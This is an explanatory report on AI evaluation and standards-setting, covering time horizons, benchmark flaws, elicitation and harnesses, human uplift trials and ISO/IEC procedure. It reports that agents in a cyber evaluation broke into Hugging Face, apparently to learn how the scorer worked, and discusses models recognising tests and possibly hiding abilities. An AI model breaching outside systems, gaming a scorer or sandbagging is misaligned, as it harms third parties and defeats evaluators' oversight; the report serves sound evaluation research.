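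A time horizon also depends on whose time the evaluator measures. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own software problems, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project.

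OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports internal data on how often the company's agents succeed at research tasks. From March to October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks needing four to eight hours. By this measure, agents still failed more than half the time at tasks much shorter than the 12-hour horizon that METR gave for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, after correcting its calculations.

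In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for tasks inside OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes inside Google. Estimates that extend METR's trend were 33 and 41 times longer, and he argues that such figures discredit using METR's chart to forecast what AI can do at work. The comparison is weakened because those estimates were extrapolated from a general index of AI ability, not measured by METR. People who know a project well also work faster than METR's contractors, which could account for a large part of the gap. But an 18-fold difference in working speed would not fully explain a 33-fold gap, and METR found that models do worse on messier tasks of the same length.

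Naam's objection is strongest when people read a time horizon as the length of a real job an employer could hand to a model. The horizon is still useful for comparing models on the same set of tasks. A rule that set a limit of, say, 16 hours would have to specify the tasks and the people whose completion times it relies on, or two evaluators could reach very different results for the same model.

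### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench wore out in another way. Its designers built it from real bug reports in public software projects. The model receives a report and the project's code and writes a fix, which hidden tests then check. El Filali and Bedar attribute the benchmark's success to this realism, since fixing bugs is a normal part of a programmer's day.

The original SWE-bench contained vague issue reports and tests that rejected correct fixes. In August 2024, OpenAI and the benchmark's designers released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that software developers had checked. It became a standard measure of coding ability, and AI companies routinely reported their models' scores on it.

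OpenAI abandoned the benchmark 18 months later. On 23 February 2026 it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of those problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, the news site The Decoder reported. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The remaining 362 may include more flawed problems, though probably at a lower rate, because OpenAI only audited problems that models often failed.

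The audit also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems, which makes results on the flawed tests harder to interpret. Suppose a report calls for a new function without naming it, and the hidden test accepts only the name that the original programmers chose. A capable model that picks another sensible name fails, while a model that has memorized the published fix passes.

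OpenAI is not a neutral judge of SWE-bench Verified, since its competitors also report scores on it, but Epoch AI also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. Human checking in 2024 had removed many bad problems, but some of the remaining faults mattered only once models could solve most of the other problems.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set from the data company Scale AI, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, five months after dropping Verified. A regulation that named the leading coding benchmark in January 2026 would have needed two amendments by August. It could have avoided both by instead requiring evaluators to test models on real software repairs and check a sample of failures by hand.

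### Simulated attacks and real systems

Cybersecurity evaluators can build longer tests by linking many small problems. The UK AI Security Institute's main network range, a set of computers that imitates a company's network, tests agents on a 32-step attack. The agent starts with little access and has to explore the network, find passwords and weaknesses, and move from machine to machine until it controls them all. The institute estimated that a human expert would need well over a working day to finish.

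The institute counts how many steps an agent completes, so the range could distinguish between models long before any finished the attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, though it did not succeed on every attempt. The range could still measure how reliably a model finishes, but not whether it could take an attack further. Completing the range also does not prove that a model could successfully attack a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no staff watching for intruders and responding to them.

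Realistic cyber tests are useful because they give agents the tools to attack something, but those tools can also work outside the test. In 2026, agents under evaluation reached real outside systems. In the most prominent case, in July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The same kind of behaviour had made GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon hard to calculate a month earlier, but this time it affected a company with no part in the test.

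Secure test environments therefore became part of good evaluation practice. An evaluator has to confirm that the simulated network has no route to real systems, monitor the agents while they work, and be able to stop them quickly. Security was a minor concern with static question sets, because a model that only answers questions has no tools for breaking into anything. Isolation can make a test less realistic, since many ordinary tasks require internet access. The evaluator may therefore have to build copies of the outside services an agent would use.

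## Why the same test gives different results: elicitation and scaffolds

Two evaluators can give the same model the same tasks and report very different scores. In July 2026, OpenAI ran its GPT-5.6 Sol model on a public set of puzzle games. The model scored 13.3% with one version of the test software and 38.3% with another, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A score therefore describes a model together with its scaffold, prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget.

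### Why a safety test needs a model's best performance

A developer that tests for dangerous abilities uses a low score as a reason to release the model with fewer safeguards. If a badly worded prompt caused the low score, the model may still have those abilities. After the release, people who want to misuse the model may have months to try other prompts and tools, whereas METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5.

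*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques for getting more out of a trained model and converted each gain into the extra training compute a developer would have needed for the same improvement. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning a model typically cost less than 1% of what its original training did. These figures come from other researchers' published results on particular tasks, so we can't assume that gains from several techniques multiply.

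According to UK AISI, members of the international network of government AI institutes agreed in 2025 that an evaluator should test either best-case performance or performance in expected real use, depending on the evaluation's purpose. For example, a company that wants to know how often a customer service assistant gives wrong answers should test it with the settings its customers will get.

### Ways to get more from a model

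Rewriting the prompt takes the fewest resources of any step, mainly staff time. Clearer instructions help when a model has misinterpreted the task, and a different format may work better. A new prompt can also reduce refusals, which an automatic scorer may count as failures. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to distinguish refusals from a lack of capability. However, an evaluator who keeps rewording a prompt may end up with one that works only on the questions used to refine it.

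Tools can change what a model is able to do. A model that can run code can test an idea instead of working it out in text. When researchers let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra run code for a set of puzzle games, it wrote programs for each game to read the board, search for moves and plan ahead. Someone has to build and secure the tools, and the result measures the model and its tools together.

Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which take ten times as much computing as one. An attacker can see whether a break-in worked and keep the attempt that did, so for a cyber evaluation the 65% may be more relevant than the 10%.

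The formula can also mislead. Suppose the 10% is an average over ten tasks, of which the model always completes one and never completes the other nine. More attempts then don't change the score. The score also depends on how the evaluator chooses among attempts. When nobody can tell which answer is right, the evaluator may take the most common one, which can lower the score if the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

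Many recent models have a setting for how long they reason before they answer. Longer reasoning generally improves results and costs more, but the effect varies by subject. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5%, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell, so it is weak evidence of what customers can do with the model, but it could still be relevant to assessing risks inside the company.

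Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller set of examples, so unlike the other steps, it changes the model itself. It can teach a model to use a tool's commands correctly or to stop refusing test questions. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning. The evaluator needs suitable data and permission to train the model, which an outside evaluator may not have.

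Finally, an evaluator can read the records of failed runs. METR's *Guidelines for capability elicitation* (2024) distinguish real failures from "spurious" ones, which modest further work could fix. For example, a model might find the right password but type it in a format the scaffold cannot read. Fixing the scaffold and running the task again gives a better estimate of what the model can do. Reading long records takes hours of skilled work, so evaluators increasingly use other models to search them for known problems.

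### What the government institutes ask evaluators to do

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats elicitation as an experiment in which the evaluator changes a prompt or setting, records the result and tries again. The network says many of the practices in the guidance also apply to agentic tasks.

The network advises evaluators to examine two to five questions by hand first, then use about 70–80% of the test to tune the prompts and settings. The remaining 20–30% should stay unseen until the final run, and only the score from that run should be reported. Otherwise, the evaluator may pick the prompt that happened to work best on the scored questions, which the network considers one of the most common and damaging mistakes in elicitation.

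Using separate questions for tuning and final scoring makes a small test less precise. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so reserving 25% for the final score leaves about 50. For a model that answers 90% correctly, the standard error rises from about 2.1 percentage points on the full set to 4.2. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions matters more than the share. An evaluator with thousands of questions could tune on a much smaller fraction.

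The network also separates how a model produces its answers from how an evaluator scores them. The scoring should be the same for every model in a comparison. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

Evaluators should record the settings they tried and rejected as well as those they kept. They should also report how much reasoning the model used, whether its safeguards were on, and which company ran the model for them, since two providers can supply the same model with different memory limits or in a compressed form. A score well below the developer's figure may mean the evaluator received a degraded copy.

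All this is expensive for a small organisation. In 2025 the network's members could not say which elicitation steps an evaluator with limited money should do first, and the network still leaves that question open in its 2026 guidance.

### One model, two scores: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, puts an agent in simple games without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people needed, so an agent that wins can still score badly if it takes too many actions.

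When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two headline results for it on the same hidden games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

The two harnesses differ in what they let the model carry from one request to the next. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning. When the conversation grows too long, the adapter summarises the earlier part, which is called compaction.

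OpenAI had reported in July that the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a gap in the same direction.

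The Astra results also show how the steps of elicitation interact. ARC Prize ran the model at six reasoning levels with each harness:

| Reasoning level | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (thousands of dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
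| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |

More reasoning raised scores a lot with the Standard harness and hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. With either harness, the run at the maximum reasoning level cost less than the run with no reasoning, probably because a model that works out a game sooner takes fewer steps. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the small differences between the Provider Adapter scores may be chance. The 99.9% is also the best of six results, so it is fairer to compare the scores at the maximum level, 98.6% and 62.7%, which are about 36 points apart.

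The Standard figure is better for comparing models from different developers. Many news reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Those figures came from different harnesses, and the like-for-like comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%. The Provider Adapter result is more useful for judging what Astra can do in a product, because any customer can turn on the same settings. Safety evaluators should use it too, since an attacker could also turn them on.

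Even models tested with the same harness may not be tested under equal conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one point of dispute in July was whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, responded that he would accept general settings available to all of a developer's customers, but not harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark.

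There is a good reason for that line, which is that much of a model's score can come from the harness. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness that people had written for it by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The line is less clear for a safety evaluator, because an attacker who cares about only one target may accept a scaffold that works on nothing else.

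ARC-AGI-3 scores over time are easy to misread for the same reason. The table combines figures from several ARC Prize pages with a commentator's figure of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, given in Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---:|---|
| March (launch) | every frontier model tested | below 1% | Standard |
| before July | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| before July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard |
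| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| early September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| early September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | not stated |

The last three scores come from one list, ARC Prize's *Results*, which also gives Astra's Provider Adapter score without naming the harness. They are probably not comparable with the July scores. On the Standard harness alone, scores still rose from below 1% to 62.7% in less than six months.

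Some of that rise may come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Claude Opus 5 was the first model that Anthropic developed after the format became public, and its lead was much smaller on Witness, a private test of similar games, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. But ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 at only one reasoning level, so 30.2% may understate what it could do.

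Whether ARC-AGI-3 was saturated by September depends on the harness. Astra had almost no room left to improve with the Provider Adapter, but it could still gain 37 points with the Standard harness. How long a benchmark stays useful therefore depends partly on the software around the model, as well as on the benchmark's questions.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that the model is trying to perform well. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens that assumption because the model might then behave more cautiously than it would in real use, or even hide an ability on purpose. Better tools would not reveal an ability hidden in this way.

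In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets as tests or real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5. This means it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation about 83% of the time. People did better, at 0.92. Both people and models found tests easier to spot when the transcripts showed agents at work.

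This experiment measured whether models recognize a test when asked. It did not establish that they notice without being asked, or that they act differently when they do. But it suggests a problem for the agentic tasks that replaced question sets, because an agent working in a simulated company network may recognize that the network isn't real.

Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks that it seems to be in a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks them to report such remarks with the results and discuss how the remarks might affect those results. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so, which makes the absence of remarks weak evidence that the model was unaware. There is not yet an established way to measure awareness that a model does not express.

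### Which settings a written procedure could fix

If a committee had written ARC Prize's original harness into a standard in March 2026, the choice would have seemed fair, because every model got the same simple interface and all scored below 1%. By September, the standard would have been most misleading about the strongest model. An evaluator who followed it would have reported 62.7% for a model that could score 98.6% with ordinary settings from its developer.

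The same risk applies to any fixed prompt, list of tools, memory limit, number of attempts, reasoning level or budget. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but all 12 Astra runs cost more than that, so enforcing the cap would have cut them short. A rule that named the "high" reasoning level would be no safer, because developers define these levels themselves and can change what they mean.

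Other parts of the procedure depend much less on the model. A standard could require evaluators to tune on one set of questions and report results on another. It could also require them to score every model the same way, examine a sample of failures, record every setting they tried, and state whether safeguards were on. An inspector could check each of these without knowing which scaffold was best that year.

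A checkable rule about how much effort is enough is harder to write. Companies may want high scores for advertising and low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, so a rule that lets them choose the settings must guard against both. One option is to require two results. The first would use a simple common setup that stays fixed, so that models can be compared over time. The second would use the best setup the evaluator can find, including at least the tools and memory features that the developer offers customers. ARC Prize adopted a similar arrangement in September, when it said it would report results from both harnesses.

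## How human uplift trials developed, and how long they take

Human uplift trials measure how much better people do with a model's help. Evaluators want to know this because many of the risks that governments worry about involve a person working with a model, and even a model with an excellent scaffold may be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask it.

### How a trial works

The researchers recruit people who resemble the users they are concerned about, such as novices with basic scientific training. They assign participants to two groups at random, so that differences in skill and motivation between the groups arise only by chance. Both groups get the same task and the same ordinary resources, usually the internet, and one group also gets the model. Ideally, graders score the work without knowing which group produced it. The researchers can't hide from participants whether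 they have the model, and knowing they have it may make people try harder or less hard.

Suppose 15 of 50 people succeed at a task with a model's help, and 10 of another 50 succeed without it. The uplift is 10 percentage points as a difference (30% − 20%) and 1.5 as a ratio (30% / 20%). The standard error of the difference is √(0.3 × 0.7/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50), or about 8.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +27 points. That range includes both no effect and a doubling of the success rate (+20 points), so this result could not distinguish between them.

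The size of an effect also depends on whether it is reported as a difference or a ratio. A rise from 1% to 3% triples the success rate but adds only two percentage points, while a rise from 30% to 60% doubles it and adds 30. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the word "uplift" causes confusion, because safety researchers often use it for added ability that creates risk, while others use it for any improvement in people's work. It recommends naming the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison instead.

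A static question set cannot show how people and a model work together. Experts usually write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask, notice wrong answers and act on the advice. People can also get more from a model than fixed prompts do, because they can reword requests, correct mistakes and follow up. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) gives this as a reason for testing large language models (LLMs) with human participants.

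Trials can also provide information after a benchmark has saturated. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a trial run after agents saturated CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce the results of published research. Five people tried to reproduce 20 papers, and they worked faster and recovered better from obstacles with an agent's help. All five also co-wrote the study, so they may have wanted the agent to do well.

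### Trials of written plans

Two studies of biological risk appeared in January 2024. Both tested what people could write down, and neither involved laboratory work.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared 12 teams of three researchers who played attackers. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member, and experts scored the plans' feasibility from 1 to 9.

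The teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.64). The published test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the models could have lowered scores by about a point or raised them by more than half a point. Mouton and colleagues thought differences between teams mattered more than access to a model. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objected to RAND's conclusion that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack, because the study had tested only planning.

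OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4, in sessions of up to five hours. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects. Only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so the two gains don't show whether experts benefit more than students from the same model.

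By May 2025, Anthropic was using a trial to help decide how to release Claude Opus 4. The system card, the report that accompanied the model, describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte scored the plans. The comparison group averaged 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic put the uplift at 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant made at least one critical error.

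Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that five or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below the lower limit, but close enough that Anthropic could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards as a precaution.

That caution was reasonable, because the trial was too small to show whether Opus 4 was above or below the limit. Anthropic reports both averages as plus or minus 13 points. If that figure is the spread of individual scores, with about nine people per group, the 95% interval for the ratio between the averages runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If it is a standard error, the interval is much wider.

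The upper limit had a different flaw, which was that no model could have reached an uplift of five in this trial, however dangerous it was. The comparison group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold uplift. A standard that set a limit as a ratio would therefore have to control how well people do without the model. It would also need a fixed scoring guide, whereas Deloitte had updated its guide since Anthropic's previous round of testing.

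Few developers published such trials. A July 2025 table in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. It lists none for OpenAI, presumably because it excludes older studies.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

A good written plan does not show that its author could carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers should measure success at several points in a procedure to see how the AI changes what people do.

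Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in Massachusetts. The participants attempted five tasks that stood in for more dangerous work. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then assigned 76 people to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

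The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The largest gap on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. The p-value for that gap was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

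Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals share an upper end by coincidence.) If 20% of people can complete a task with the internet alone, the estimate for people with AI is about 28%, with an interval from 15% to 52%. AI access may therefore have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it, and an increase that large would matter a great deal to a safety evaluator.

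The result is therefore consistent with either no effect or a substantial one. The combined analysis gives an 85.5% probability that the models helped at least a little, but Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

The trial was imprecise because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

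n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with AI. The expected rates give 72, close to the 75 per group that the researchers planned for. With the actual rate of 6.6%, detecting a doubling to 13.2% would take about 350 people per group, or 700 in total. A trial of that size would need several times the laboratory space or several years in the same laboratory.

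Hong and colleagues got more information from the same participants by counting intermediate steps. The group with AI models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, which suggests that AI helped people start and make progress even when they did not finish. Some participants used the models lightly, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis, so better elicitation might have produced more uplift. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

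Anthropic reported in May 2025 that even its older Claude Sonnet 3.7 outscored the average expert on the Virology Capabilities Test, which the company considered saturated. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their scores on the same test, but novices with those models did not complete the core tasks more often than novices without them.

### How old the results are when they appear

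The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, about six months after the last session and nearly eight months after the first.

Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Between the first session and publication, at least three models set a new record on METR's time-horizon scale: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The last two came out after the trial ended. Over the same period, the longest horizon rose from about two hours to about 12 hours. A count based on other tests could also include Gemini 3 Pro.

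Those tests don't measure laboratory advice, so we can't use them to predict the result of a repeat trial. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND published more direct evidence in November 2026. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Its summary chart shows the accuracy of advice rising between mid-2025 and 2026. If wrong advice held the novices back, newer models could produce more uplift even if hands-on skill remains a barrier, but measuring how much more would require a new trial.

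The table compares the four biology trials.

| Trial | Participants | Time allowed | AI tested | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 main teams of three | up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | two models from summer 2023 | January 2024 |
| OpenAI | 100 | up to 5 hours | GPT-4 | January 2024 |
| Anthropic | 8–10 per group | up to two days | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | May 2025, in the models' system card |
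| Hong and colleagues | 153 | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | leading models of mid-2025 | February 2026 |

A developer can fit a two-day planning trial into the testing of a new model. An eight-week laboratory trial would delay most releases, and recruitment and analysis take additional time. The fastest trials are the least realistic, and Anthropic calls text-based trials much weaker stand-ins for real situations.

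Academic journals can add a longer delay. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, tested whether ChatGPT helped 573 consultants with data science tasks outside their expertise. It did, but the consultants were no better at answering technical questions once they had to work without it. The trial used GPT-4, a model from 2023. Nature Human Behaviour published the paper in 2026, according to the Japanese HeadTopics news item *AIでドーピングしたコンサルの実力は*. The finding about learning may well apply to later models, but the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much they would help.

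Long trials also lose participants. Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* describes an October 2026 working paper on 133 patent lawyers, of whom 91 completed all three months. Lawyers with an AI drafting tool wrote better drafts. Dropouts make any trial less precise, and they bias the result if people leave because of the group they were assigned to.

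### When people refuse to work without AI

METR's trials with software developers show how serious that bias can become. For the first, published in July 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers, Fortune reported. The developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to save them time, but tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

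METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. In February 2026, METR (2026) called these results an unreliable signal and said it was redesigning the study.

The developers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

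Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time on four of them, saving 20% of the total time. If the developer withholds two of those four tasks from the study, the measured saving on the remaining eight is only 12.5%, even if METR assigns and times them perfectly. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate how much AI speeds developers up.

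METR considered raising pay and shortening trials, which might persuade more people to work without AI. It also considered assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. This would stop developers from choosing tasks strategically, but even more of them might refuse to join. Another option was to give everyone the same task.

In November 2026 METR piloted a fixed-task trial in which the comparison group used an older AI model instead of working without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. METR published the pilot as a research note, which goes through less review than its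 full studies.

This design measures what a newer model adds to an older one, not what AI adds in total. An evaluator could try to combine several such trials. If a third model gave a speed-up of 1.5 over Fable 5, multiplying that by the speed-up of Fable 5 over Opus 4.6 would suggest a speed-up of 2.7 over Opus 4.6. This estimate is reliable only if the participants and the task are comparable in both trials, and each trial requires a model that its developer may later withdraw.

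Biology trials have had less trouble finding people to work without AI, but the usual comparison group is changing there too. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search engines as well as chatbots, and 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. In 2025, Anthropic measured success against what people could do with 2023 tools. A standard that adopted that rule would keep the same baseline for years, but its comparison group would look less and less like people working with the resources ordinarily available at the time.

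## How ISO and IEC standards are drafted and revised

Changing a test in an international standard requires votes from many countries. SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee that writes AI standards, had 31 voting members and 16 observers in December 2020, according to ISO. By contrast, an evaluator can redesign a test as soon as it stops working, as METR did when developers became reluctant to work without AI.

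Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook for ISO and IEC committees, sets out the procedure for drafting and revising standards (ISO/IEC, 2026). The current edition came into force on 5 October 2026. Rossi (2026), ISO's director of standardization and technical policy, announced in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* that this edition would replace separate supplements for ISO, the IEC and their joint committee on information technology. AI standards already in draft when it took effect began under the older rules.

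### From proposal to publication

Any national standards body can propose a standard. If the subject is still too new, the committee can first study it as a preliminary item, which lapses after 24 months unless it becomes a proposal. The countries that have joined the committee as voting members, called participating members, then vote on whether to start the project. Approval requires a two-thirds majority and a promise from at least four countries (five in larger committees) to supply experts. A committee can ask to proceed with fewer when very few countries have the necessary knowledge, which may well be true of frontier AI evaluation.

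| Stage | Document | What the members decide | Ballot or comment period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | new work item proposal | whether to start the project | 12 weeks, or 8 if necessary |
| Preparatory | working draft | what the first full text should contain | none |
| Committee | committee draft | whether they agree on the technical content | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | enquiry draft | whether national bodies accept the text, and what still has to change | 12 weeks, or 8 for a revised draft |
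| Approval | final draft | whether to accept the text as it stands | 6 weeks |
| Publication | International Standard | nothing further | none; publication within 6 weeks |

A working group of experts writes the working draft. The committee stage is countries' main opportunity to influence the technical content. Members comment on the draft, the committee responds to every comment, and the chair judges whether there is consensus. If there isn't, the committee circulates another draft, with another comment period of at least eight weeks. If an important group remains opposed, the committee's leaders have to try to resolve its objections, but no group has a veto. The chair can skip the committee stage if the experts already agree.

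The enquiry draft goes to every national body, including those outside the committee. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments aren't counted. Suppose 30 participating members vote, 21 in favour and 9 against, and 10 other countries vote, 8 in favour and 2 against. Support among participating members is 70%, which is enough, but the draft fails because 11 of the 40 votes, or 27.5%, are against.

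Countries can still ask for technical changes at the enquiry stage. If the draft passes and the committee makes no technical changes, ISO and the IEC publish it without another vote. If the committee does make changes, it can hold one more enquiry vote on the revised text or move to a final draft.

The technical content can no longer change once the final draft goes out. ISO and the IEC may correct obvious editorial errors, but they keep all other comments for the next review. They allow up to 12 weeks to circulate the final draft, six weeks for the vote and up to six for publication. A new standard may therefore leave out anything evaluators learned in the 24 weeks before its publication.

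### Time limits

If every stage happens once at its default length, the ballots and comment periods add up to 38 weeks. They add up to only 20 weeks in a project with an eight-week proposal ballot, no committee draft and no final vote. Writing, meetings, translation and responding to comments therefore take up most of the time in a typical project.

ISO and the IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months. The project must also reach the enquiry stage at least six months before that limit. A committee can obtain one extension of up to 12 months for an International Standard. It is also supposed to cancel or convert a project that is likely to finish after companies have adopted something else.

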